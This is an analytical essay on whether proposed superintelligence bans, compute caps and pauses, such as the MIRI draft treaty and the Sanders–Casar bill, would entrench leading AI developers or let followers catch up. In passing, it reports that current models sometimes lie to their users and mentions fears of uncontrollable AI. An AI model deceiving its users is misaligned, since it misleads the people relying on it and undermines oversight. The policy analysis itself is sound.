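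DuPont also wanted the United States to divide the shrinking supply by giving existing producers free tradable permits, and it opposed alternatives such as an auction. Free permits would let the producers keep the scarcity profits that would go to the government in an auction. DuPont could thus hope to earn more on the old product while it lasted and then lead the market for its replacement. Keohane and colleagues describe the evidence about permits as anecdotal, and both findings concern what the producers supported, not how much they earned.

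DuPont could profit from the ban on CFCs because people still needed refrigerators and had to buy a replacement, which DuPont was ready to sell. A ban on superintelligence would not obviously create that kind of demand. Customers would keep the models they already use, which are a poor substitute for superintelligence, and the ban would give them no reason to pay more.

A ban that ends once scientists and the public are satisfied, as the October 2025 statement proposed, might come closer to profiting a company it restricts. A company that expected to be first with a convincing method of control might see such a ban much as DuPont saw the end of CFCs, as a rule that would remove the alternatives to a product only it could supply. This would be a large gamble, because the company would have to persuade scientists and the public before it earned anything, and by then its competitors might have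 learned the method too.

### Web vendors after the EU's data protection law

Critics of technology regulation most readily cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. The websites were more likely to keep large vendors than small ones, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, and vendors belonging to Google and Facebook increased their relative share.

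The law bound Google as much as anyone, and Google still gained on its smaller competitors. This was probably because websites feared penalties for a vendor's mistakes and trusted a large company to comply, or at least thought that choosing one would be easier to defend. If so, small vendors lost customers even if they complied fully, which is a harsher form of raising rivals' costs than imposing audit fees.

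By the end of 2018, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared, but they persisted among advertising vendors, the group regulators watched most closely. The figures are also shares of a market that had shrunk, so they do not show that Google made more money than it would have without the law.

The GDPR regulated how companies handled data in products they already sold, which gave their customers a reason to worry about which supplier they chose. Mandatory audits or approvals for AI models could easily do the same, and a cautious hospital or bank might then drop a small developer in favour of Anthropic or Google. A ban on systems that neither the small developer nor the hospital has would not give the hospital a reason to switch.

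## Whom would the proposed bans bind?

Advocates reply that a ban would stop the leaders and leave everyone else alone. This is nearly right for the shortest proposals, which forbid superintelligence and leave the details for later, but it becomes less accurate as proposals get more specific. Inspectors cannot test for superintelligence before somebody has built it, so drafters limit things that inspectors can measure, such as computing power. Those limits also bind developers who have no plans to build superintelligence.

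### Bans on superintelligence alone

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 would prohibit only the development of superintelligence, and only until scientists and the public were satisfied that it was safe. It specifies no agency, penalty or computing threshold, and it needs no exemptions because it would not restrict anyone else. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, signed it along with more than 800 other prominent people. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Browne proposed that the United Kingdom first prohibit superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere.

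In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, Leahy and Alfour set out the similar but fuller position of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a global prohibition. They think a country does well to ban superintelligence even if others do not. Governments would regulate and monitor its "precursors" (the chips, techniques and existing AI systems needed to build it) under an international agreement that would take effect only once a critical mass of states had joined. The penalties they suggest are for countries, which might face export controls for building data centres above a certain size, and sanctions or a trade embargo for automating too much of their economies.

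Leahy and Alfour also name the companies they have in mind. They write that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have publicly said they are building superintelligence, and that Anthropic describes the same goal as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In China, Alibaba pursues it openly. A startup that adapts somebody else's model to read X-rays or draft contracts would not have to stop anything, so the advocates' reply holds for a ban in this form.

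ControlAI's plans for precursors are harder to judge, because Leahy and Alfour give no threshold for training. They reject a ban on new American data centres, which Sanders had proposed in a bill in March (U.S. Senate, 2026). But some of their complaints point towards rules that would hurt the companies behind the leaders. They say American companies have undermined national security by, among other things, releasing open-source software and publishing key techniques, though they do not explicitly ask for a law against either. If Congress passed one, the leaders would lose some prestige and perhaps some recruits, while their followers would lose much of what they learn from.

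### The draft treaty and its thresholds

The most exact proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Each government would enforce the limits on everyone in its territory. The drafters would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limited computation instead:

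- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros).
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must disclose all its code and data in advance and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be physically present at the site. It may use only techniques on an approved list.
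- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

A technical body could authorise exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities it considered safe, even above the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using the models they already have, which would also affect how developers rank under the treaty. Anyone who owned more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to register every such cluster, with the chips' serial numbers where available.

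The penalties range from diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions to direct action to disrupt a project. The draft also requires the coalition to assume that any developer that exceeds the limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence, even if it was a small company that had miscounted.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running efficiently, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The other times in the table follow from those two. The costs are based on a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, so they might cost a few times as much. The last row is the threshold in the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026.

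| Size of run (FLOP) | What changes above this size | Time on 16 H100s | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft: developers need approval | 1 week | $5,600 |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft: ban on further training of existing models | 10 weeks | $56,000 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: ban on all training | 2 years | $560,000 |
| 10²⁵ | Sanders–Casar bill: pause applies | 20 years | $5.6 million |

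These sums are small for the industry. Even if a 10²⁴ run really costs several times the figure in the table, many startups could pay for one, but the treaty would forbid it. The approval requirement applies to much smaller runs. A university group planning a $6,000 training run would first need two governments to send inspectors to the building. Scher and colleagues chose 10²² partly so that hobbyists would not exceed the threshold by accident. That seems right for hobbyists, but a startup with a few dozen chips would exceed it routinely.

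Erickson's complaint about audits is partly valid here, because preparing the disclosures and waiting for inspectors would cost about as much for a small run as for a large one. The treaty would also make this middle band more important than it is now, since developers could not legally compete above it.

### How many developers are above the line?

According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. There must be fewer developers than models, because the leading developers have each trained several. If the average was three, which is a rough guess, there were between 17 and 33 developers. The number of developers has almost certainly grown since.

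Even the lower figure includes many more companies than the few that critics usually mean by the leaders. It includes DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, whose V3 and R1 used about 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. The treaty would therefore stop second-rank developers as well as the leaders, some of them before they had trained anything as large as the models the leaders could keep selling.

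The leaders would lose far more money, though. The largest data centres hold the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s. A data centre of that size would reach the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours, on the assumptions in the table. Its chips would have cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, and its owner presumably bought many of them to train models larger than anyone else's.

The owner could still use the chips to run existing models for customers, so the investment would keep some of its value, depending on how many customers wanted those models. But the owner could not legally train a successor to its best product, or even retrain that product from scratch if the original had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit on further training would also prevent large improvements to the existing version.

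The leaders also could not count on resuming where they left off. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of demonstrated success in solving problems of AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and a development project under global monitoring. Governments might also insist on measures against the concentration of power. A company that waited out the ban, hoping to be first to market afterward, could lose that position to an international project. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the downsides of their plan, along with losses to industry and financial markets.

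### Falling thresholds and forbidden research

Objectors reply that a threshold which spares small developers today will soon bind them. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite research estimating that the computation needed has historically fallen by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a treaty that began by banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would have to lower the limit to 10²² in a little over four years to keep capability capped at the same level. The lower limit would forbid every run that the original draft allowed with approval, including some that 16 chips could finish in little more than a week.

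Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. According to Leahy and Alfour, OpenAI may have spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2, an early language model, and an equivalent model now costs about $73 to train.

The drafters expected the thresholds to change. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the technical body could change them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. The same procedure could raise the thresholds, but an agency that fears superintelligence will more often want to lower them. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous if algorithms keep improving, but they do not want governments to monitor those computers.

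Scher and colleagues propose that governments prohibit research that advances frontier AI by improving algorithms. Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower reports. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible and to leave room for AI built for specific uses, such as driving.

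If the research ban worked, the thresholds could stay roughly where they were. But the ban would bind a professor with no large computer as tightly as it bound Anthropic's scientists. It would also remove a small developer's best chance against a large one, which is to find a method that gets more out of less computation. The list of approved techniques would have a similar effect on medium-sized runs, because a newcomer could not use its own invention until the authorities approved it.

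The advocates' reply therefore fails for this treaty in the long run, because either the thresholds fall until they reach small developers or the research ban reaches them directly. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but argue that preventing superintelligence requires them. Someone who shares their view that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable could reasonably accept the harm to small developers, but would have to defend the treaty on those grounds and drop the claim that it would affect only the leaders.

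### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Sanders's office has published the full text. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would permanently ban anyone in the United States from building or deploying superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

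Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that a person who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves it. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

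Penalties like these weaken the argument from compliance costs, because a prison sentence is as serious for someone at a large company as for someone at a small one. Large companies do have an advantage in finding out what the law means. If the definitions are vague, a company with a large legal department can learn how close it may safely come to the legal limit, while a startup with one lawyer may stay well below it.

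#### What counts as superintelligence?

The early summary's very broad definition covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, OpenAI's newest product might have been illegal under the summary's wording, and the new agency would have supervised its destruction.

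A law that destroyed OpenAI's best model would have been unlikely to protect the company. The same definition would also have covered its followers' models once they became as good. The words about easy modification would have been especially difficult for developers of open-weight models, who cannot control what other people do with a model after its release.

The published bill is narrower on this point. Stan says it defines superintelligence as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Critics who still object to the word "match" are criticizing an earlier version. The leading developers have reason to worry about the new wording too, because whether the best models of late 2026 already beat people at most tasks depends on which tasks a court would count.

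Another provision could reach much further. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan described self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds milder than a ban.

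The difference matters a great deal to smaller developers. Small models can deceive people too, and Scher and colleagues note that current models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' efforts. A literal ban on any system capable of deception would cover much of what companies of every size now sell. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors probably intend something narrower, but a small company would want the narrower scope written into the statute.

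#### From pause to charter

The pause is better targeted at the leading developers. Its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times MIRI's limit, so an American startup could still train a model the size of DeepSeek's R1 during the pause. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also have been below the threshold. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach it in a little over a day.

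The sponsors clearly meant to stop the largest companies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to those promises.

This advantage would also shrink over time. If algorithms improved threefold each year, then in about two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. Congress or the department would then have to lower the threshold to keep the pause effective, which would extend the pause to companies of DeepSeek's size. If they left the threshold alone, Ball's objection to fixed thresholds would apply. A pause of a few months would avoid both problems, but this one has no fixed end. A president who disliked the new department could delay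 staffing it, and the pause would last as long as the delay.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reported that the company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The bill would replace its pause with licensing, so critics who ignored the ban on superintelligence could make all their older arguments against the charter, and Ng's complaint about pulling up the ladder applies well to it. The leaders would need charters immediately, while a startup would need one when it was ready to train its first model above 10²⁵, which is also when it might begin to threaten them.

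A startup that stayed below the threshold would need no charter, so the scheme would not affect it. For a startup that wanted to grow past the threshold, the effect would depend on rules the department has yet to write. A charter that took two months and required a modest fee would barely slow a company able to pay for such a large run, but a two-year wait or a requirement for a long safety record could keep that company out of the market.

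The bill also could not order foreign developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba to pause, though it would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues, who share part of that concern, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If so, the American leaders would lose their position during a long pause unless export controls held their Chinese competitors back.

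## Would a cap freeze the ranking of developers or let followers catch up?

A pause that bound only American companies would let foreign ones catch up. A cap that binds every developer can also let followers catch up, because it stops whoever reaches it first while those below keep improving. Amodei relied on this in August 2026 when he said that his version of pacing would not constrain the companies catching up. A cap would preserve the ranking only if the followers stopped improving too, or if the leader kept some other advantage after they had drawn level.

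Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why leaders normally stay ahead even though training gets cheaper every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs let more developers reach a level that only the richest could once afford, but they also let the richest reach a higher level than before. If performance hits a ceiling, the leaders' gains shrink while followers keep improving. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so building a better digit reader now gives a developer little advantage.

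Pilz and colleagues considered technical and practical ceilings. A legal cap differs because legislators can set it below what the leaders have already built, and they can lift it.

### An example with assumed figures

Suppose a leader trains its models with 100 times as much computing power as a follower, and each company's computing power triples every year. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and that both companies get these improvements at the same time.

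| Rule | Time until the follower draws level |
|---|---|
| No cap | Never |
| Cap at the leader's level | 4.2 years |
| Cap at the leader's level, lowered as algorithms improve | 2.1 years |
| Cap at the follower's level, leader's old model stays in use | 4.2 years |
| The same, with algorithm research banned | Never |
| Cap at the follower's level, leader's old model withdrawn | At once |

Without a cap, both companies grow at the same rate and the gap stays at 100. The follower passes the leader's present level after a couple of years, but by then the leader has advanced too.

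A cap at the leader's level stops the leader's computing power from growing, while the follower needs to increase its own 100-fold to catch up. If the follower triples its computing power every year, this takes about 4.2 years. Better algorithms don't change that time, because the leader can also use them to retrain its own model at the cap. If regulators keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady, the leader loses that benefit. The follower then gains ninefold a year from algorithms and computing power together, and catches up in half the time.

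If the cap is set at the follower's level, neither company may train a model larger than the follower's present one, but the leader still has a model that took 100 times the computation. The follower has to make up the whole difference with better algorithms, which again takes 4.2 years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If the law also bans research on algorithms, the follower can never catch up. If the law instead requires the leader to withdraw its larger model, the two companies are equal immediately.

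The critics' argument is therefore strongest against a low cap that is combined with a research ban and leaves existing models on the market. MIRI's draft treaty has all three features, so it comes closer to freezing the ranking than a looser cap would, even though its penalties and thresholds may seem harsh on the leaders.

A permanent cap at the leader's level would erode its lead, but a temporary one might only suspend it, unless the follower used the time to win customers and raise money. A limit on training runs doesn't stop the leader from buying chips, which it needs to serve customers. If its stock of chips keeps tripling, it will still have 100 times the follower's computing power on the day the cap ends, and it could restore its old lead with a single training run.

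### Current growth rates

The table assumes that followers grow as fast as the leader, so it understates how far slower-growing followers would fall behind without a cap. The computation behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of AI progress kept by the research institute Epoch AI. If the leader kept up that pace, a follower that only tripled its computing power each year would go from 100 times behind to about 850 times behind in 4.2 years, the time it would need to catch up under a cap.

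How quickly followers would reach a cap depends on their budgets. A follower that spends the same amount every year gains computing power only as chips improve. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the follower would need 11.5 years to increase its computing power 100-fold. It would need five years if its computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as the total power of AI chips sold each quarter has. At the frontier's rate of fivefold a year, it would need a little under three years, but few companies can raise that much money, and investors might hesitate to fund a large training run that could at best match the leaders.

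The starting gap may be smaller than 100-fold. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 86 times the 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-5 took only about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5, and an 11-fold gap would roughly halve the follower's waiting times in the table. Epoch AI labels the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative".

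GPT-5 also scored higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines results from many tests, although OpenAI trained it with about an eighth as much computation. It also took less computation than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes this to post-training, in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. A leader that reaches a cap on computation may therefore keep improving its models for some time, which would make it harder for a follower to catch up.

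### Would better algorithms reach the followers?

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates between about threefold and fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a gain of fourfold to eightfold for two generations of Meta's Llama models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. A follower relying on algorithmic progress alone would close a 100-fold gap in 6.6 years at twofold a year, two years at tenfold, and 14 months at fiftyfold. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a still higher rate among developers reproducing what others have achieved, though the discussion beneath it gives reasons to think this is too high.

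These rates might not continue under a cap, because they come from a period when developers kept training larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which newer methods saved far more computation in large runs than in small ones. As Epoch AI describes the results, switching from an older design to a modern transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, a cap that fixed the scale would slow the progress that followers depend on. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the computation used to train Kimi K2.5, so the pattern may not hold for commercial models.

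Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the same pattern as moderate evidence that governments could not hold back algorithmic progress without also limiting computing power. MIRI's draft treaty would limit both. If the limit on computing power slows algorithmic progress by itself, the research ban adds less to the treaty's effect on the ranking than the example implies, because followers would have struggled to catch up even without the ban.

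The example also assumes that improvements reach everybody at once, which they no longer do. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, algorithms and data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread mostly when employees change jobs, something leaks, or a second team makes the same discovery. Suppose a leader's private methods improve fourfold a year and a follower's threefold. Even if both train at exactly the cap, the leader's advantage grows by a third every year. A cap on computing power would then let the leader widen its lead through research, rather than freeze the ranking, and the leaders can afford the largest research teams.

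### Caps on a single measure

A cap may be easier to exceed than its drafters expect. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and the loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Companies could agree not to go below a given loss until they were better able to understand and monitor their models.

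The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Epoch AI's frontier has lately been rising by 14 points a year, so the 22-point difference represents about a year and a half of progress. A leader at the loss limit could keep improving through reinforcement learning while a follower was still spending money on pretraining to reach it.

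Drawing on Kaplan's reply, Lorica adds that companies could use the wait to look for better training methods. This would help the leader even if it strictly obeyed the limit, because it could use those methods as soon as the limit rose.

### How far behind are the followers?

The measured gaps are much shorter than the example's 4.2 years. In 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. The average gap in the same data is 8 points, which is about seven months at 14 points a year. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

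Open models show a similar lag in hacking ability, one of the dangers that limits are supposed to address. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the leading open model six to seven months behind in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the two countries' best models "has closed almost completely". It bases this on a 2.7% lead for Anthropic's top model in March 2026, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The two findings are compatible,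 because a small difference in score can still take several months to make up.

Followers have evidently found ways to manage with less computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the 147.4 of xAI's Grok 4, which came out less than seven months earlier. The difference is well within the margin of error, but Kimi K2.5 used only one eighty-sixth of the computation. No plausible rate of algorithmic progress explains a gap that large. xAI probably got less from its computing power than OpenAI did, and Moonshot may have had better data.

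If a cap held the leaders at the level of their best released models, the strongest followers would probably match them within a year, which would hurt the leaders' business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Anthropic can charge more than the developers of those models partly because it keeps releasing better models, which a cap would prevent.

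A much lower cap would not have this result. Kimi K2.5 took several times more computation than MIRI's draft would allow, so Moonshot could not legally train another model of that size, let alone a larger one to match the leaders.

### Old models under a new cap

Grandfathering would let companies keep large existing models that no competitor could legally build. Customers who wanted that level of ability would have to buy it from one of the few companies that had built such a model before the law took effect. Those companies would still compete with one another, but not with new entrants. This is the strongest version of the claim that a ban entrenches the leaders, and it doesn't require them to have written the law or to find compliance cheap.

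The advantage would fade as the models aged. Their training data would go out of date, and a strict limit on further training would make them hard to update. Followers would improve their smaller models as far as the rules on research allowed.

Open-weight models already above the cap would also remain in use. In spring 2026 the best of these on Epoch AI's index was Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, compared with 159.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. A startup could keep building products with Kimi K2.6 even if the cap blocked its own training plans. Grandfathering might therefore preserve a gap of about eight points between the leaders and everyone else, much less than a 100-fold difference in computing power suggests.

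Withdrawing the old models would remove the leaders' advantage, but the people who use them would lose a lot. It would also be easier to enforce against OpenAI than against Moonshot, because OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, while nobody can recall Moonshot's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. An order to withdraw every model above a low cap could leave the open models as the best available, at least to people willing to break the law.

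Leading developers may also have stronger models that they haven't released. The record that OpenAI published in November includes an internal model, which appears separately in the chart accompanying *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). If a law exempted every model trained before a certain date, a leader could release a stronger model it had already trained after the cap took effect. The measured lags, which mostly compare released models, would then underestimate how long followers needed to catch up. Legislators could avoid this by exempting only models already on sale, though companies might respond by rushing unfinished models to market before the deadline.

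Followers could catch up faster by distilling the leaders' old models, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. If the follower in the example could save that much, its remaining gap would be only threefold, and at threefold growth a year it would catch up in about one year instead of 4.2. Modern models are vastly larger and do far more, so distilling them is unlikely to give exactly the same result.

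Distillation can help followers get close to the leader's model, but it is a poor way to overtake it, so followers who rely on it stay behind in an open race. This limitation would matter less under a cap, because the leader could not legally train a better successor. The leader might protect itself by restricting who could use its model or how much of its output they could see. It would have more reason to do so once it could not replace the model, although every restriction would also put off some paying customers.

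### Customers, data and chips

Companies with equally capable models wouldn't necessarily be equally successful. Pilz and colleagues warn that leaders may keep dominating a market after losing their technical advantage, because customers find it troublesome to switch. Their example is Google, which in 2023 was building its chatbot into its search engine and office software. A cap that let a dozen developers reach the same level could therefore help Google more than any startup. It might also hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, which have fewer older products to build a model into.

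Some customers benefit from even a small advantage over their rivals. A trading firm profits from being slightly faster than other traders, and a litigant wants a better argument than the other side's. Pilz and colleagues expect leading developers to keep such customers even when their lead is marginal.

Developers could also get around a cap on computation by improving their training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. Under a cap, they could add the money they had planned to spend on larger training runs, and most followers could not match them.

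The effect on chips is harder to predict. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, reasons that if leaders could no longer improve their models by training larger ones, they would need fewer training chips, so the price would fall and newcomers could afford to reach the same level. Some of the leaders' researchers might also leave to start companies. Caputo was writing about a natural limit, when pretraining seemed to be running out of data. OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 has made that prediction outdated, but the reasoning still applies to a limit that governments impose.

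Caputo also describes how it could fail. "Reasoning" models give better answers when they compute for longer before replying. If training no longer distinguished one developer from another, the company with the most chips for running models could offer longer reasoning at a lower price, and it might also be able to run models on the chips it had bought for training. The scarce resource would then be chips for running models, which the largest companies would still own.

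The leading developers do not own all of the world's AI computing power, however. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together were probably using less than half. A follower with customers could rent much of the computing power it needed. Epoch AI expected the top developers' share to grow, so renting may be harder by the time any cap takes effect.

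### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Some critics accused signatories with AI businesses of wanting time to catch up with OpenAI. The obvious target was Elon Musk, who signed the letter and set up xAI the same year.

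This accusation describes the opposite of entrenchment, and it fits the letter's wording better because the letter set the limit at the leader's level. OpenAI would have had to stop, while everyone else could have trained models as powerful as GPT-4. A critic could consistently accuse one group of wanting a pause to catch up and another of wanting a low cap to stay ahead, but the two groups would want different rules.

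A six-month pause would not have helped a distant follower much. In the example, it would reduce a 100-fold gap to about 58-fold. Participants in a later debate on pausing AI also doubted that the letter would have set OpenAI back at all. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. No pause took place, and by July 2025 Musk's xAI had carried out the largest training run then known. Musk may have signed to gain time, or he may have feared the technology and built his own when nobody stopped. The thousands of other signatories included many scientists with no AI company to protect.

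Another argument in the same debate, which did not depend on motives, was that if only some developers obeyed a pause, the others would gain on them, and the most safety-conscious companies would be the most likely to obey. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* made a similar objection to a pause in the United States alone. Chinese developers lagged the American frontier by an average of about seven months from 2023 to 2025, so a six-month American pause would use up most of a lead that size.

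Some participants turned this into a proposal that the leading developers stop shortly before AI became dangerous, for slightly less time than their rivals needed to catch up. The leaders would use almost all of their lead time for safety research but stay in front, so the plan would deliberately preserve the ranking. Another participant, Quintin Pope, regarded centralised power as the main danger and said he would support rules that helped small developers catch up.

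### Belrose's argument about a sudden jump

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in that debate, argued that pausing could concentrate power. Governments that stopped developers from training larger models would probably still let chips improve. When the pause ended, developers could suddenly train far larger models, and capabilities might jump. One or a few systems could then get far ahead of all others before anyone had time to find and correct their faults. Belrose was worried mainly about AI systems that people could no longer control, but if a company kept control of the leading system, that company would hold the power.

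At the current rate of improvement, chips bought with the same money would be 1.2 times as powerful after a six-month pause and about seven times as powerful after a five-year pause. Frontier training usually grows by a little less than seven times in a year, so the jump after five years would be abrupt but perhaps manageable. It would be much larger if companies had kept buying chips during the pause to run their existing models, and the company with the most chips would gain the most.

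Supporters of a pause had several replies:

- A short pause would not leave time for much hardware to accumulate, particularly if it came just before the danger did.
- David Manheim wanted governments to use a pause to set up an agency that would monitor frontier models. Developers would then resume under supervision.
- Enforcement would involve tracking advanced chips in any case, so governments could limit the stockpile as well as the training.

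A regulator could also raise the cap in small steps. Belrose doubted that politics would allow it, because pressure to lift the pause would mount as countries outside it caught up. Matthew Barnett, another participant, thought that a pause without an end date would either collapse, causing the sudden jump that Belrose feared, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to sustain. Astral Codex Ten replied to the fear of world dictatorship that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. This makes dictatorship seem less likely, but a treaty that failed partway through would produce the jump.

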